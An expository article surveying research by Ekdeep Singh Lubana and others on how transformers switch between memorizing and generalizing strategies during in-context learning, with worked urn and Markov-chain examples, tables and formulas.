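# Ekdeep Singh Lubana's research on memorizing and generalizing strategies in in-context learning

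## In-context learning and two ways to do it

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to learn a task from its input text, with no change to the network itself. For example, a shop worker might paste three customer messages into a chatbot, each followed by one of the shop's own codes ("K2" for a late parcel, "K7" for a broken item), then add a fourth message without a code. The chatbot supplies the right code, although nobody trained it on those codes.

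Most research on in-context learning concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the training data. The weights stay fixed after training. The sequence the model is processing is its context, and in-context learning is the model's use of that context to adapt its predictions.

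Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a machine-learning researcher, completed a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*. According to the biography for Lubana's February 2026 talk *Bayes-ed*, the doctorate was joint with Harvard's Center for Brain Science, and Lubana then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Harvard's Physics of Intelligence programme before joining Goodfire, a startup that works on understanding and controlling AI systems.

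Lubana's main work on in-context learning is in two papers. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found four strategies in the models' predictions. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why a model would adopt one strategy and later switch to another. Two more papers deal with large language models: *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2024), by Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

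### Two predictors and an urn

In this work, a strategy is a rule for turning a context into a prediction. Researchers run the rule on the same contexts as the model and measure how closely the two sets of outputs agree. Wurgaft and colleagues compare their models with two such rules. A small version of their Balls & Urns experiment shows how the rules differ.

Suppose a model is trained on sequences of balls drawn from two urns. The balls are red or blue, with 80% red in the first urn and 20% red in the second. A coin toss decides which urn each sequence comes from, and every ball is put back before the next draw. The model is then given a new sequence of two reds and a blue, and has to estimate the probability that the next ball is red.

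The memorizing predictor, M, assumes that the current urn is one of those seen in training. Before any draws, it gives each urn a probability of one half, called the prior. The likelihood of an urn is the probability that it would produce the observed draws, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the second. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each urn given the draws. Here it is 0.8 for the first urn and 0.2 for the second. The posterior prediction is the average of the two urns' shares of red, weighted by the posterior: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

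The generalizing predictor, G, assumes that the current urn could be any urn from the distribution that the training urns came from. Let that distribution make every share of red between 0 and 1 equally probable. The steps are the same as for M, except that they run over a continuum of possible urns, so integrals replace the sums. The integral of w × w²(1 − w) over all shares w is 1/20, the integral of w²(1 − w) is 1/12, and the first divided by the second is 0.60. There is a shortcut that always gives the same answer: add one to the count of reds, and divide by the number of draws plus the number of colours, which here is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). (Wurgaft and colleagues leave the number of colours out of the denominator when they print this formula in an appendix, but without it the probabilities add up to more than one.)

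Both predictors use the context and are Bayesian, differing only in their priors. Park and colleagues call the first kind of strategy "retrieval" and the second "inference".

The difference shows when the balls come from an urn that was not in the training data. Suppose that urn is exactly half red, and 100 draws give 55 reds and 45 blues. For M, each red multiplies the odds in favour of the first urn by four and each blue divides them by four, so the surplus of ten reds brings the odds to 4¹⁰, more than a million to one. M therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the first urn and predicts red with probability 0.80. G predicts red with probability 56/102, or about 0.55.

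Those 100 draws are typical. In 100 draws from a half-red urn, the difference between the two colour counts has a standard deviation of ten, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of draws. A longer context therefore tends to make M more confident in a wrong answer. Park and colleagues say more generally that retrieval does worse on new tasks, especially when the context is long.

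They score such errors with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. For a prediction p and a true distribution q, it is the sum over all outcomes of p × log(p/q). They test each model both on tasks seen in training (in-distribution) and on new tasks from the same source (out-of-distribution). The table shows the results of both tests for the urns, using natural logarithms.

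| Urn and draws | True share of red | M predicts | G predicts | KL for M | KL for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training urn, 2 red and 1 blue | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.105 |
| Training urn, 80 red and 20 blue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New urn, 2 red and 1 blue | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| New urn, 55 red and 45 blue | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.193 | 0.005 |

On a training urn, M predicts better than G early in the sequence because it has only two candidates to choose between. G catches up as the draws accumulate, but M's early advantage gives it a lower training loss. No predictor can do better than M on average over sequences from the training urns.

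### Two findings from 2023

Real transformers do not simply settle on M, and two groups showed this in different ways before Lubana and colleagues took up the question.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained models on linear regression tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. An input was another list of eight numbers, and its target was the sum of the products of matching entries, plus random noise. The model saw up to 16 inputs from a single task and had to predict each one's target from the input–target pairs before it. The researchers drew D hidden lists from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and used only those lists in training, where D is the task diversity. They then tested the models on both the training lists and new ones from the same distribution.

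M and G have exact forms here too. M averages the D training lists, giving more weight to those that better fit the pairs in the context. G is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a list to the pairs by reducing squared error while pulling the list's entries towards zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like M, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. Above 64, they began to beat M on new tasks, but their training loss was higher than M's. A sharper change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Raventós and colleagues found it by holding D fixed and giving the model more sequences from each task. Below this threshold, the extra sequences moved the models towards M, as would be expected of any model. Above it, they made the models more like ridge regression on both old and new tasks.

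The threshold was too low for the training tasks to have simply covered the space of possible tasks, which would make M and G equivalent. When Raventós and colleagues lengthened the lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list. M still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks when the transformers had already matched ridge regression. The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to the transformers' departure from M, the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues object to the label because ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer under a wider prior.

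It is less clear whether a model above the threshold would keep generalizing forever. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes a critical diversity, about 7,000 tasks in its experiments, beyond which a model never memorizes. The evidence is that as diversity approached that figure, the time to memorization grew roughly as the inverse square of the remaining gap. This is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that something never happens. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards M even at high diversity.

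The second finding, which concerns time, comes from *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of images of handwritten characters. Each model received eight labelled images and then a ninth, the query, whose label it had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either find a matching image in the context and copy its label, or store the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights. Singh and colleagues call the first method in-context learning and the second in-weights learning. In this task, M amounts to in-weights learning, which doesn't need the context at all.

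The researchers used two tests to distinguish the two strategies. In one, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence, so a model could beat the 50% chance level only by copying from the context. In the other, no image in the context matched the query, so only stored labels could help.

Accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then declined over tens of millions of training steps. Meanwhile, accuracy on stored labels rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up did not show the decline because its training runs ended at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Later work uses the term "transience" for this loss of an acquired ability to handle new tasks. It appeared in models of every depth that Singh and colleagues tried, and also when they replaced the images with token representations from the LLaMA language models.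 The decline was gentler when they used more characters. A moderate penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularization, seemed to remove the decline over the training times they tested, but those models stored few or no labels.

The decline is odd because every training sequence contained a matching image, so copying was sufficient. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the reason lies in how transformers copy. Attention heads let a transformer draw on earlier positions in its context. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and uses what followed it to predict the next one. Because attention spreads its weight over many positions, the match is never exact, so stored labels might give a slightly lower loss in the long run. The researchers had somewhat better evidence that the two mechanisms compete for capacity in the network, since the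 decline was gentler in wider models. Singh (2025) revised this account two years later in a doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*. In it, Singh reports that the strategy that eventually prevails shares two of three sub-circuits with the copying strategy, and so helps it emerge before displacing it.

### Why generalize at all?

Raventós and colleagues tested a version of the idea that a model generalizes because it is too small to memorize thousands of tasks. They blurred M, so that each training task became a small cloud of similar tasks, and the transformers still did better on new tasks than the blurred predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues add that many solutions fall short of memorizing, and that lack of capacity does not explain why a model would learn the one that matches the true source of the tasks.

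Unfinished training is another natural explanation. But when Raventós and colleagues trained small models for four times as long, up to two million steps, the threshold did not move. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) nevertheless explains transience as underfitting. On this view, a model moves toward M from the start, but it first learns a truncated version of M with only the simpler, low-degree terms, which happens to be close to G. Wurgaft and colleagues instead treat M and G as separate hypotheses, with training shifting the balance between them. Either way, M has the lower loss on the training data, so why does the model generalize at all, and why, in many cases, only for a time?

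## Four strategies that compete during training

Park and colleagues wanted to study in-context learning on sequences whose order matters, as it does in text but not in draws from an urn. They therefore trained their transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Weather would be a Markov chain if the probability of rain were 0.7 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry day, regardless of the weather on earlier days. A chain's transition matrix lists all these probabilities, with one row for each current state.

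The chains have ten states, so each matrix has 100 entries. Park and colleagues drew each row uniformly at random from all sets of ten probabilities that add up to one. They generated a fixed set of D chains this way before training, where D was a power of two from 4 to 2,048. For each training sequence, they picked one chain and ran it for 512 states. A two-layer transformer had to predict each next state from the ones before it, with no label for the chain. Every sequence was new, so the model could memorize the chains but not the sequences.

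To test a model, Lubana and colleagues gave it 400 states from a Markov chain, either one used in training or a new one. They then computed the transition matrix implied by its predictions and measured that matrix's KL divergence from the chain's true matrix.

### A grid of strategies

Retrieval and inference differ here in the same way as M and G do for the urns. Because the order of states also matters, a strategy can count either how often each state occurs or how often each transition occurs. Park and colleagues call these counts unigram and bigram statistics.

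| | Counts single states | Counts transitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval** | Finds the training chains whose long-run state frequencies fit the context, and predicts from their matrices | Finds the training chains whose transition probabilities fit the context, and predicts from their matrices |
| **Inference** | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred in the context | Estimates a new transition matrix from the context, and predicts from that |

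Transition retrieval is M for this task. It gives each training chain T a weight, which is the prior probability of the chain multiplied by its likelihood:

weight(T) = prior(T) × T(x₁→x₂) × T(x₂→x₃) × … × T(xₜ₋₁→xₜ)

Here T(i→j) is the chain's probability of moving from state i to state j, and x₁ to xₜ are the states in the context. If the current state is i, the prediction for state j is the weighted average of the chains' own probabilities:

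P(next = j) = Σ weight(T) × T(i→j) / Σ weight(T), with both sums over the D training chains

As with the urns, each observed move multiplies the odds between the candidate chains. A context of 400 states contains 399 moves, so nearly all the weight usually ends up on one chain.

Transition inference is G. It ignores the training chains and uses the counts in the context:

P(next = j) = (1 + number of moves from i to j) / (10 + number of moves from i)

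If the chain has left state 3 forty times and gone to state 7 twelve of those times, the prediction is 13/50, or 0.26. This applies the shortcut from the urn example to one row of the matrix. The added 1 keeps the prediction above zero for moves that have not yet occurred.

### Two tests and a map

Park and colleagues used two tests to place each model on the grid. In one, they shuffled the context, which keeps the count of each state but destroys the order. A large rise in the KL divergence shows that the model relied on transitions.

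The other test detects retrieval. The researchers drew D new random chains that were not used in training, and gave the model a sequence from yet another chain. They measured the distance from the model's predictions to the nearest training chain and to the nearest new chain. These distances should be equal on average if the model only infers, but the distance to the training chain should be smaller if it retrieves.

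Plotting the two scores against D and the number of training steps shows four phases, one for each strategy. Comparing the model's predictions directly with those of the four strategies shows the same phases. With 4 chains, the model moves from single-state inference to single-state retrieval and then to transition retrieval. With 2,048 chains, it moves from single-state inference to transition inference and stays there for the rest of training, about 108,000 steps. At 839 steps, the error on new chains drops abruptly once the number of chains reaches about 64, and above that number the models do almost equally well on old and new chains.

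A transition-based strategy always appeared after a single-state one, presumably because it needs a more complicated circuit. Park and colleagues tested this by making each token encode the latest transition as well as the state. The model could then count transitions without first pairing up neighbouring states, and the single-state retrieval phase disappeared.

### Fitting a mixture

Near the boundaries between phases, no single strategy describes a model well. Park and colleagues therefore approximated the model's output probabilities with a weighted average of the four strategies' outputs, a method they call linear interpolation of algorithms (LIA). They chose nonnegative weights that add up to one and minimize the squared difference between this average and the model's predictions on sequences from the training chains.

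The remaining error was around 0.001 in most conditions and about 0.005 at the phase boundaries. To test whether any four strategies would fit this well, the researchers also tried decoys, such as a rule that always predicts state 0. With four decoys alone, the weights barely changed during training and no phases appeared. When the researchers added the decoys to the real strategies, the decoys received almost no weight anywhere.

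In a harder test, weights fitted on training chains also predicted a model's performance on new chains, where retrieval and inference give very different answers. The predictions followed the rises and falls in performance during training, but the predicted error was always slightly too high. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on retrieval when a sequence comes from a training chain, which a single set of weights cannot capture.

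### Transience at 64 chains

LIA is most informative at D = 64, where the model gains and then loses the ability to handle new chains. Single-state inference dominates for the first few hundred steps. At around 600 steps, the error falls sharply on both training and new chains as transition inference takes over. After about 1,000 steps, transition retrieval slowly starts to replace it. The error on training chains then continues to fall while the error on new chains rises.

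Retrieval has the advantage on training chains because it only has to identify one chain out of 64. Inference has to estimate 100 probabilities, and after 400 states it has only about 40 observations for each row of the matrix.

With ten states, the closest training chain is a poor substitute for a new one. Park and colleagues found that a new chain is typically further from its nearest neighbour in the training set than from the average of the whole set, and that adding more training chains makes little difference. A longer context therefore hurts retrieval on new chains, as it did with the urns, because it concentrates the weight on one neighbour.

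They also tried an extreme case, a context that repeats 0, 1, 2. Random chains of the kind used in training would almost never produce it. While single-state inference dominated, the model's predictions did not depend on the last state, so it could not continue the pattern. Under transition inference, its accuracy rose to 100%. Later in training, the model followed the training chain with the most similar transitions and generated a different sequence, and its accuracy fell back to one third.

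### What moves the boundaries

A model four times as wide needed 1,024 chains instead of 64 before transition inference appeared. Because the wider model can still implement inference, Park and colleagues infer that it reaches the retrieval strategies sooner. The size of the feedforward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, had a similar effect. With much smaller blocks, 32 chains were enough for transition inference, while with much larger ones it never appeared with 64. The number of attention heads made little difference. When the chains had only two states, which made them easy to memorize, transition inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

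Park and colleagues found that smaller models were better at reaching transition inference when all models were trained with the same estimated compute. They had at first found that only models above a certain size generalized to new chains, which agreed with a 2022 result by Kirsch and colleagues. But they had trained every model for the same 10,000 steps, and larger models learn more per step. Equalizing compute gave small models many more steps, and the size threshold disappeared. Park and colleagues withdrew their earlier finding and argued that the same problem affected the 2022 result.

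### Is it really a competition?

LIA cannot establish that the strategies are separate mechanisms inside the network that suppress each other, as the word "competition" suggests. Its weights must add up to one, so a gain for one strategy always appears as a loss for another. A single mechanism that changed gradually could produce the same curves.

Park and colleagues therefore looked inside the models for stored chains. They computed the next-state probabilities that each of the 256 neurons in the last feedforward block would produce on its own, then searched for the neuron whose probabilities were closest to a given row of a chain's matrix. Some neuron will always come fairly close by chance, so the useful comparison is between chains from the training set and chains the model had never seen.

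| Training chains (D) | Average KL, seen chains | Average KL, unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The evidence is good at D = 4. At D = 2,048 a small gap is expected, because the model is using inference. But at D = 64 the gap is only 0.02, even though the model should have returned to retrieval by the end of training. Sixty-four chains have 640 rows, too many for one neuron each, and Park and colleagues argue that the model spreads each row over several neurons. That is plausible, but it means the method is weak in the range where transience occurs.

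Attention patterns offer some further support. In a model with one attention head per layer, also trained on 64 chains, an induction head was visible at step 855 but was gone by the end of training. Park and colleagues left causal tests to future work, and also the question of whether the inference circuit remains, unused, after the model switches to retrieval.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy, provides causal tests. The researchers reproduced the four phases in a similar two-layer transformer. They then cut the connections between its components one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. From these measurements they identified a circuit for each phase.

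Both transition-based circuits begin by pairing each state with the one before it. For inference, an induction head in the second layer averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. For retrieval, the second layer instead averages an encoding of every pair in the sequence, and the result, called a task vector, indicates which training chain generated the sequence. The last feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state to make a prediction. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. When they replaced the task vector from one chain's sequence with one from another chain's sequence, the model switched to the second chain's transition probabilities.

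The researchers had to keep many more connections in the retrieval circuit to recover the model's performance at 64 and 128 chains, although swapping task vectors still worked at both sizes.

In their account of the diversity threshold, two circuits compete in a more literal sense. Suppose the model's output is a mixture of the two, θ × a + (1 − θ) × b. Training increases θ whenever circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does. Each circuit's share of the mixture also scales its learning signal, so the circuit with the smaller share learns more slowly. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

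The induction head forms at about the same time however many chains the model trains on, whereas memorizing takes longer with more chains. In these experiments, the threshold was about 94 chains, above which the induction head started to form before single-state retrieval could prevent it. Near that threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head early or failed to form one within 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues tested whether timing determines the outcome by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain had produced each sequence, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold.

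The estimated limit of about 7,000 chains, beyond which a model might never return to retrieval, seems to depend on capacity, so a race does not explain everything. In a simplified version of the retrieval circuit, the corresponding limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, until the vector was large enough to hold a whole transition matrix. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector cut the limit by a factor of ten.

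The stripped-down circuit also shows that matching outputs are not enough to identify a mechanism. It had no induction head, but its predictions came close to those of transition inference when the task vector was large enough and the training data were sufficiently diverse.

### Rivals that help each other

Circuits can also cooperate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reused the handwritten characters from the 2023 transience experiments, but with a smaller transformer that had two attention layers and no feedforward blocks. Each sequence had two labelled images and a query, and one of the labelled images showed the same character as the query.

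The model again copied labels from the context at first, then switched to a strategy that used the stored link between a character and its label. This strategy was not pure memorization, because it worked only if the correct label was somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong image. The researchers tracked the change by swapping the two labels in the context. Early in training the model gave the swapped label, and by the end it gave the one from training.

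The two strategies shared the second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model, the behaviour barely changed at any point after copying first appeared. The switch between strategies took place in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead.

This sharing helps copying to emerge. On data that only copying could solve, with labels reassigned in every sequence, a new model learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. That layer might have helped because its original model had copied earlier in training, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a model whose training had never made copying useful. These also worked, but only if they came from a middle stretch of training,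 between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. With layers taken after the later strategy had fully formed, copying did not emerge at all.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a small mathematical model of two strategies with three components each. The strategies share two components, and a penalty discourages the network from keeping both of the unshared ones. Copying is faster to learn, but only the other strategy can bring the loss to zero. If both strategies can do so, the faster one persists. Based on this result, they made the matching image in the context identical to the query, removing the differences in handwriting between them. Copying then persisted, and it also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model.

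The Markov-chain models may work similarly, since both transition-based circuits rely on the first layer's attention to the previous state. The race experiments do not settle this because they test transition inference against single-state retrieval, which does not use that attention.

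## Why a model switches: the trade-off between loss and complexity

Induction heads cannot explain every case of transience. The transformers in Wurgaft and colleagues' Balls & Urns experiment have only one layer and never form an induction head, yet with a moderate number of urns they also generalize at first and memorize later. To explain these models as well as the others, Wurgaft and colleagues used rational analysis, an approach John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. It explains a learner's behaviour as the best adaptation to its environment, given its goal and the limits on its computation. For a transformer, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low loss, and the limits come from the network's architecture and the training procedure. The researchers used only the models' outputs, not their weights.

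### Four premises

The first premise is that a model's predictions are a weighted average of M's and G's. If M gives red a probability of 0.80 and G gives it 0.55, a model with a weight of 0.3 on M predicts 0.625.

To see where a model lies between the two, Wurgaft and colleagues compute its relative distance. Here d is the distance between two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence averaged over both directions or, for regression, by Euclidean distance:

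r = [d(model, G) − d(model, M)] / d(G, M)

relative distance = (r + 1) / 2

The score is 0 for a model that behaves exactly like G and 1 for one that behaves exactly like M. The researchers calculate it by assuming that the model lies on a straight line between G and M. If the model is off the line, the score can fall below 0 or above 1, in which case they set it to 0 or 1.

The second premise is that the weights are posterior probabilities. M and G already apply Bayes' rule within a sequence to infer the current task. Wurgaft and colleagues call their model hierarchical because it adds a higher level, where the training data gradually change the probabilities of M and G.

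The third premise concerns the speed of this change. An ideal Bayesian learner would extract all the information in every training sequence, but neural networks do not. Their excess loss after n steps typically follows a power law, A/n^α. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess over N steps and divide the total by the loss that a Bayesian learner would remove in one step. This gives an effective amount of data proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

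The last premise is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler functions before complex ones. Wurgaft and colleagues give each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). K is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it, and β adjusts for how hard that program is for a transformer to implement.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's Python code and data with four standard compressors and taking the smallest result. M's data include a table of all D training tasks, so M's complexity grows with D, while G's stays the same.

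### From the premises to a switching time

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so their logarithms add. For a predictor Q with average loss L(Q) on the training tasks, this gives:

log P(Q | training data) = −γN^(1−α) × L(Q) − log 2 × K(Q)^β + constant

Subtracting the expression for G from the one for M gives the log posterior odds, η:

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
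|---|---|
| η | Logarithm of the odds of M against G, positive when M is more probable |
| N and D | Number of training steps and number of training tasks |
| ΔL(D) | G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's |
| ΔK(D)^β | M's extra complexity penalty, log 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β) |
| α | How fast the returns from further training diminish |
| β | How steeply the penalty rises with program length |
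| γ | The scale of the evidence from training |

M's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and G has the rest. The model switches when the two terms are equal, which happens at step N*:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, the loss gap is 0.1, and the complexity penalty is 20. The evidence for M is then 0.1 × √N.

| Training steps | Evidence for M | Log odds | M's weight |
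|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 36,100 | 19 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 44,100 | 21 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The generalizing strategy dominates early because it is simpler. The memorizing strategy fits the training data better, and this advantage grows with every training step while the penalty for its complexity stays fixed, so it eventually takes over, which makes the generalizing strategy transient.

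More training tasks delay the switch because M has a longer table to store and because its predictions on those tasks become more like G's, which narrows the loss gap. If the penalty doubles to 40 and the gap halves to 0.05, the switch moves from 40,000 steps to 640,000. A researcher who stopped both runs at 100,000 steps would see memorization in the first and generalization in the second. In this account, a task-diversity threshold can therefore depend on how long the model was trained.

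The derivation is loose because Wurgaft and colleagues treat γ as a constant. By definition, γ contains the predictor's average loss, which differs between M and G and changes with D.

The formula also fails at the start of training. At N = 0 the evidence term vanishes and G receives nearly all the weight, but an untrained network can't generalize. In regression, for example, a model may begin by predicting the average target whatever the context. The researchers therefore exclude the earliest steps of each run, before any mixture of M and G fits the model's predictions reasonably well.

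### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and classification. In the classification task, the context contains noisy items labelled 0 or 1, followed by a query, which is a new noisy copy of one of them. M ignores the context and compares the query with the items stored from training, while G compares it with the labelled items in the context.

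They varied the context length, the size of the tasks and the width of the network, which produced 72 maps of behaviour across N and D. Each map covers 11 training runs, with D between 4 and 4,096. For each map they fitted only α, β and γ, holding out 20% of the conditions. LIA, which needs separate weights for every condition, would have required more than 900 fitted values for many of these maps.

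| Setting | Measure of fit to the transformer's predictions | Mean score | Correlation between M's fitted weight and relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls & Urns | Spearman rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R², the share of variance explained | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are very good fits for three parameters. However, the scores do not all measure the same thing, and a rank correlation only compares the order of the values. The correlations in the last column are also less independent than they look, because the researchers fitted the formula to the predictions used to calculate relative distance.

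Both exponents seem to be necessary. Without α, memorization came much too early, and without β the complexity penalty was far too severe.

Wurgaft and colleagues had to correct the complexity estimate by hand in the three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items. With few training items, M and G had similar losses and compressed code of about the same size, so the formula gave little reason to favour M, but the transformers still behaved like M. Multiplying the size of G's code by five improved the fit, although the formula still gave M too little weight at some low diversities. Evidently, a short Python program can be hard for a transformer to implement. The researchers call the assumed link between code size and complexity for a transformer a crucial limitation.

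The weights depend on N and D but not on the sequence in the context, which is another weakness. A full Bayesian treatment would also count how well M and G had predicted that sequence so far. This can matter a lot on new tasks. The 55 reds and 45 blues from the half-red urn are about two million times more probable under G than under M, which should move almost any mixture towards G. The fits do not test this, because they use only sequences from training tasks. Park and colleagues found a related problem when weights fitted on training chains overestimated the error on new chains.

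Matching predictions may not reveal what a model has inferred about the task, either. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. They had each model continue a prompt many times and estimated the task from each completed sequence. The spread of these estimates approximates the model's implied posterior over tasks.

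Both the threshold and transience appeared in these posteriors for urns, regression and Markov chains. For urns, the posteriors showed the threshold even though comparing predictions at the same prompt length did not. But when Aswadi and colleagues gave a regression model trained on eight tasks a prompt from a new task, its implied posterior matched neither M nor G. They could not tell whether the model differed from both or their sampling method had failed.

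### Later switches and wider networks

The formula predicts that the switching time grows faster than linearly with D. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns, training models for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million with 256 and 10 million with 512. The switching time did grow faster than linearly, but with 256 and 512 urns the models moved towards M more slowly than the formula predicted.

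This experiment used a learning rate that fell during training, because models trained at a constant rate often stopped short of full memorization. According to the formula, M's weight should approach 1 whenever M has the lower loss, but in many runs the relative distance levelled off earlier. Lowering the learning rate sometimes prevented this. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its starting value, but not with 5,000. In other runs, the plateau returned with longer training. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for these plateaus.

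Wurgaft and colleagues also expected the complexity penalty to be smaller in larger networks. Wider networks memorized at higher task diversities, as Park and colleagues had found with Markov chains, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Width does not appear in the formula, though, so the theory suggests the direction of this effect but cannot predict its size.

### Does memorization continue above the threshold?

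Wurgaft and colleagues say their results refute Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, more training brings models closer to G. Over 100,000 steps, the predictions of regression models trained on 256 and 512 tasks moved closer to both M and G but approached M faster, so the relative distance rose.

For example, suppose M and G are 10 units apart, and a model starts 4 units from G and 9 from M. Later it is 3 units from G and 7 from M. The model is now closer to G, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.30.

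Raventós and colleagues measured the distance to G, and the new runs agree with theirs on that measure. The two groups disagree about what would happen with much longer training. At D = 64, the distance to G shrinks for a while and then grows. Wurgaft and colleagues think the same reversal would probably occur at every diversity they examined, although it might take a very long time. Their formula gives a finite switching time whenever M is even slightly better on the training tasks.

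Gibson and colleagues, who share an author with Wurgaft and colleagues, disagree. Their proposed limit of about 7,000 Markov chains also fits the fraction of chains that their models memorized. The formula has no such limit because it treats complexity as a penalty that enough evidence can always outweigh. A network without the capacity to store the tasks would keep generalizing however much evidence favoured M.

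### Measuring complexity in the network

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also explain transience as a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity in the trained network. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is a kind of effective parameter count. They estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises. A solution counts as simple if many nearby weights work almost as well.

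They take their formula from a theory of Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many different weights can produce the same function. With n training samples, and ignoring smaller terms, it is:

log odds of M against G = nΔL − Δλ × log n

ΔL is again G's loss minus M's, and Δλ is M's local learning coefficient minus G's. Here the evidence grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty grows much more slowly. If M has lower loss and higher complexity, G is again favored early and M later.

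With few tasks, networks that had learned M had a lower estimated complexity than those that had learned ridge regression, and training led directly to M. So memorizing can be the simpler solution for a network. Compressed code did not capture the same pattern in Wurgaft and colleagues' classification experiments. The estimated complexity of the networks that had learned M rose with the number of tasks, and it exceeded that of the ridge regression networks at about the task diversity where transience began.

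The estimate of M's complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, even though M had more to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks had only partly implemented M. They also cannot measure M's complexity at task diversities where no network learns M, so their predictions are qualitative.

Their theory also implies that models should eventually adopt M at any finite task diversity. In practice, models trained on 362 or more tasks approached ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, which their experiments did not distinguish between: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to keep learning, or a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training.

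### Generalization as underfitting

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, by Joseph Turnbull and Jamie Simon, bases its underfitting account on kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and so have no circuits that could form or compete. On linear regression, kernel machines learn M's polynomial terms in order of degree.

The first term applies the average of the training tasks' hidden lists to the new input. The next important term has degree three, because it multiplies each target in the context by its own input and by the new input. The sum of these products over the examples estimates the hidden list from the context, much as ridge regression does. With 16 examples and lists of eight numbers, the estimate averages 16/(16 + 8 + 1), or 64%, of the true list.

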